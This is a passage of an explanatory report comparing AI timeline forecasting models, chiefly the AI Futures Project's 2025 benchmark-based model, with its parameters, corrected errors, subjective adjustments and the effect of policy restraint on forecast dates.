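In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a model based on benchmarks rather than comparisons with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks now give better evidence about the compute requirement. The model starts from METR's time horizon trend and estimates when an AI system could do all the coding work at a leading AI company. It then estimates how quickly AI would take over the rest of AI research, such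 as choosing which experiments to run.

The three models differ in what they treat as uncertain.

| Model | Has a probability distribution | Comes from outside as a path | Calculated inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors, 2020 | Compute requirement | Hardware prices, algorithmic progress, spending | Date |
| Davidson, 2023, with his own settings | None | Growth of investment before and after wake-up | Part of hardware and algorithmic progress, date |
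| AI Futures, 2025 | Parameters such as how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments | Compute and staff of the leading company | Algorithmic progress, date |

The AI Futures model runs many simulations with different parameter values, so it comes much closer to a full range than Cotra's did. But it takes projections of compute and staff as inputs, and unless the simulations vary these too, the range is still conditional on them. The median date for a superhuman coder is five years later than in the group's previous model, and slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of that.

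Other choices moved the date more. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model puts full coding automation in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. With plain exponential growth, the date is 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time is about four months. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which favours the earlier dates. But Kokotajlo had warned in December that the fast trend since 2024 might come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain.

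Mistakes in a model can matter as much as its inputs. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that outside critics found bugs and other weaknesses in the group's earlier model. Correcting them moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Varying the old model's parameters would not have accounted for errors in its code.

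Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore adjust the new model's results by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his dates and widened his distribution in both directions. These adjustments are subjective, but they cover errors that a simulation can't capture.

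Deliberate restraint is harder to include. The AI Futures post attributes slower growth in compute and staff to limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. Crox says that political barriers are outside the scope of Davidson's model and are a major reason why progress may be slower than it predicts. A date from either model is best read as the date if developers go as fast as is technically feasible. That condition excludes a law that caps training runs, an agreement between governments to slow down, and a company's decision to stop, which OpenAI made more than once in 2026.

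This omission affects the late end of the range far more than the early end, since restraint can delay a milestone but can hardly bring it forward. A reader correcting for it should therefore extend the late end more than the early end. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2035 if developers go as fast as they can. A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of restraint strong enough to delay it past 2035 should lower the 60% to 45%. The same reader should barely change the probability for next year unless a long pause is already likely to begin within months.
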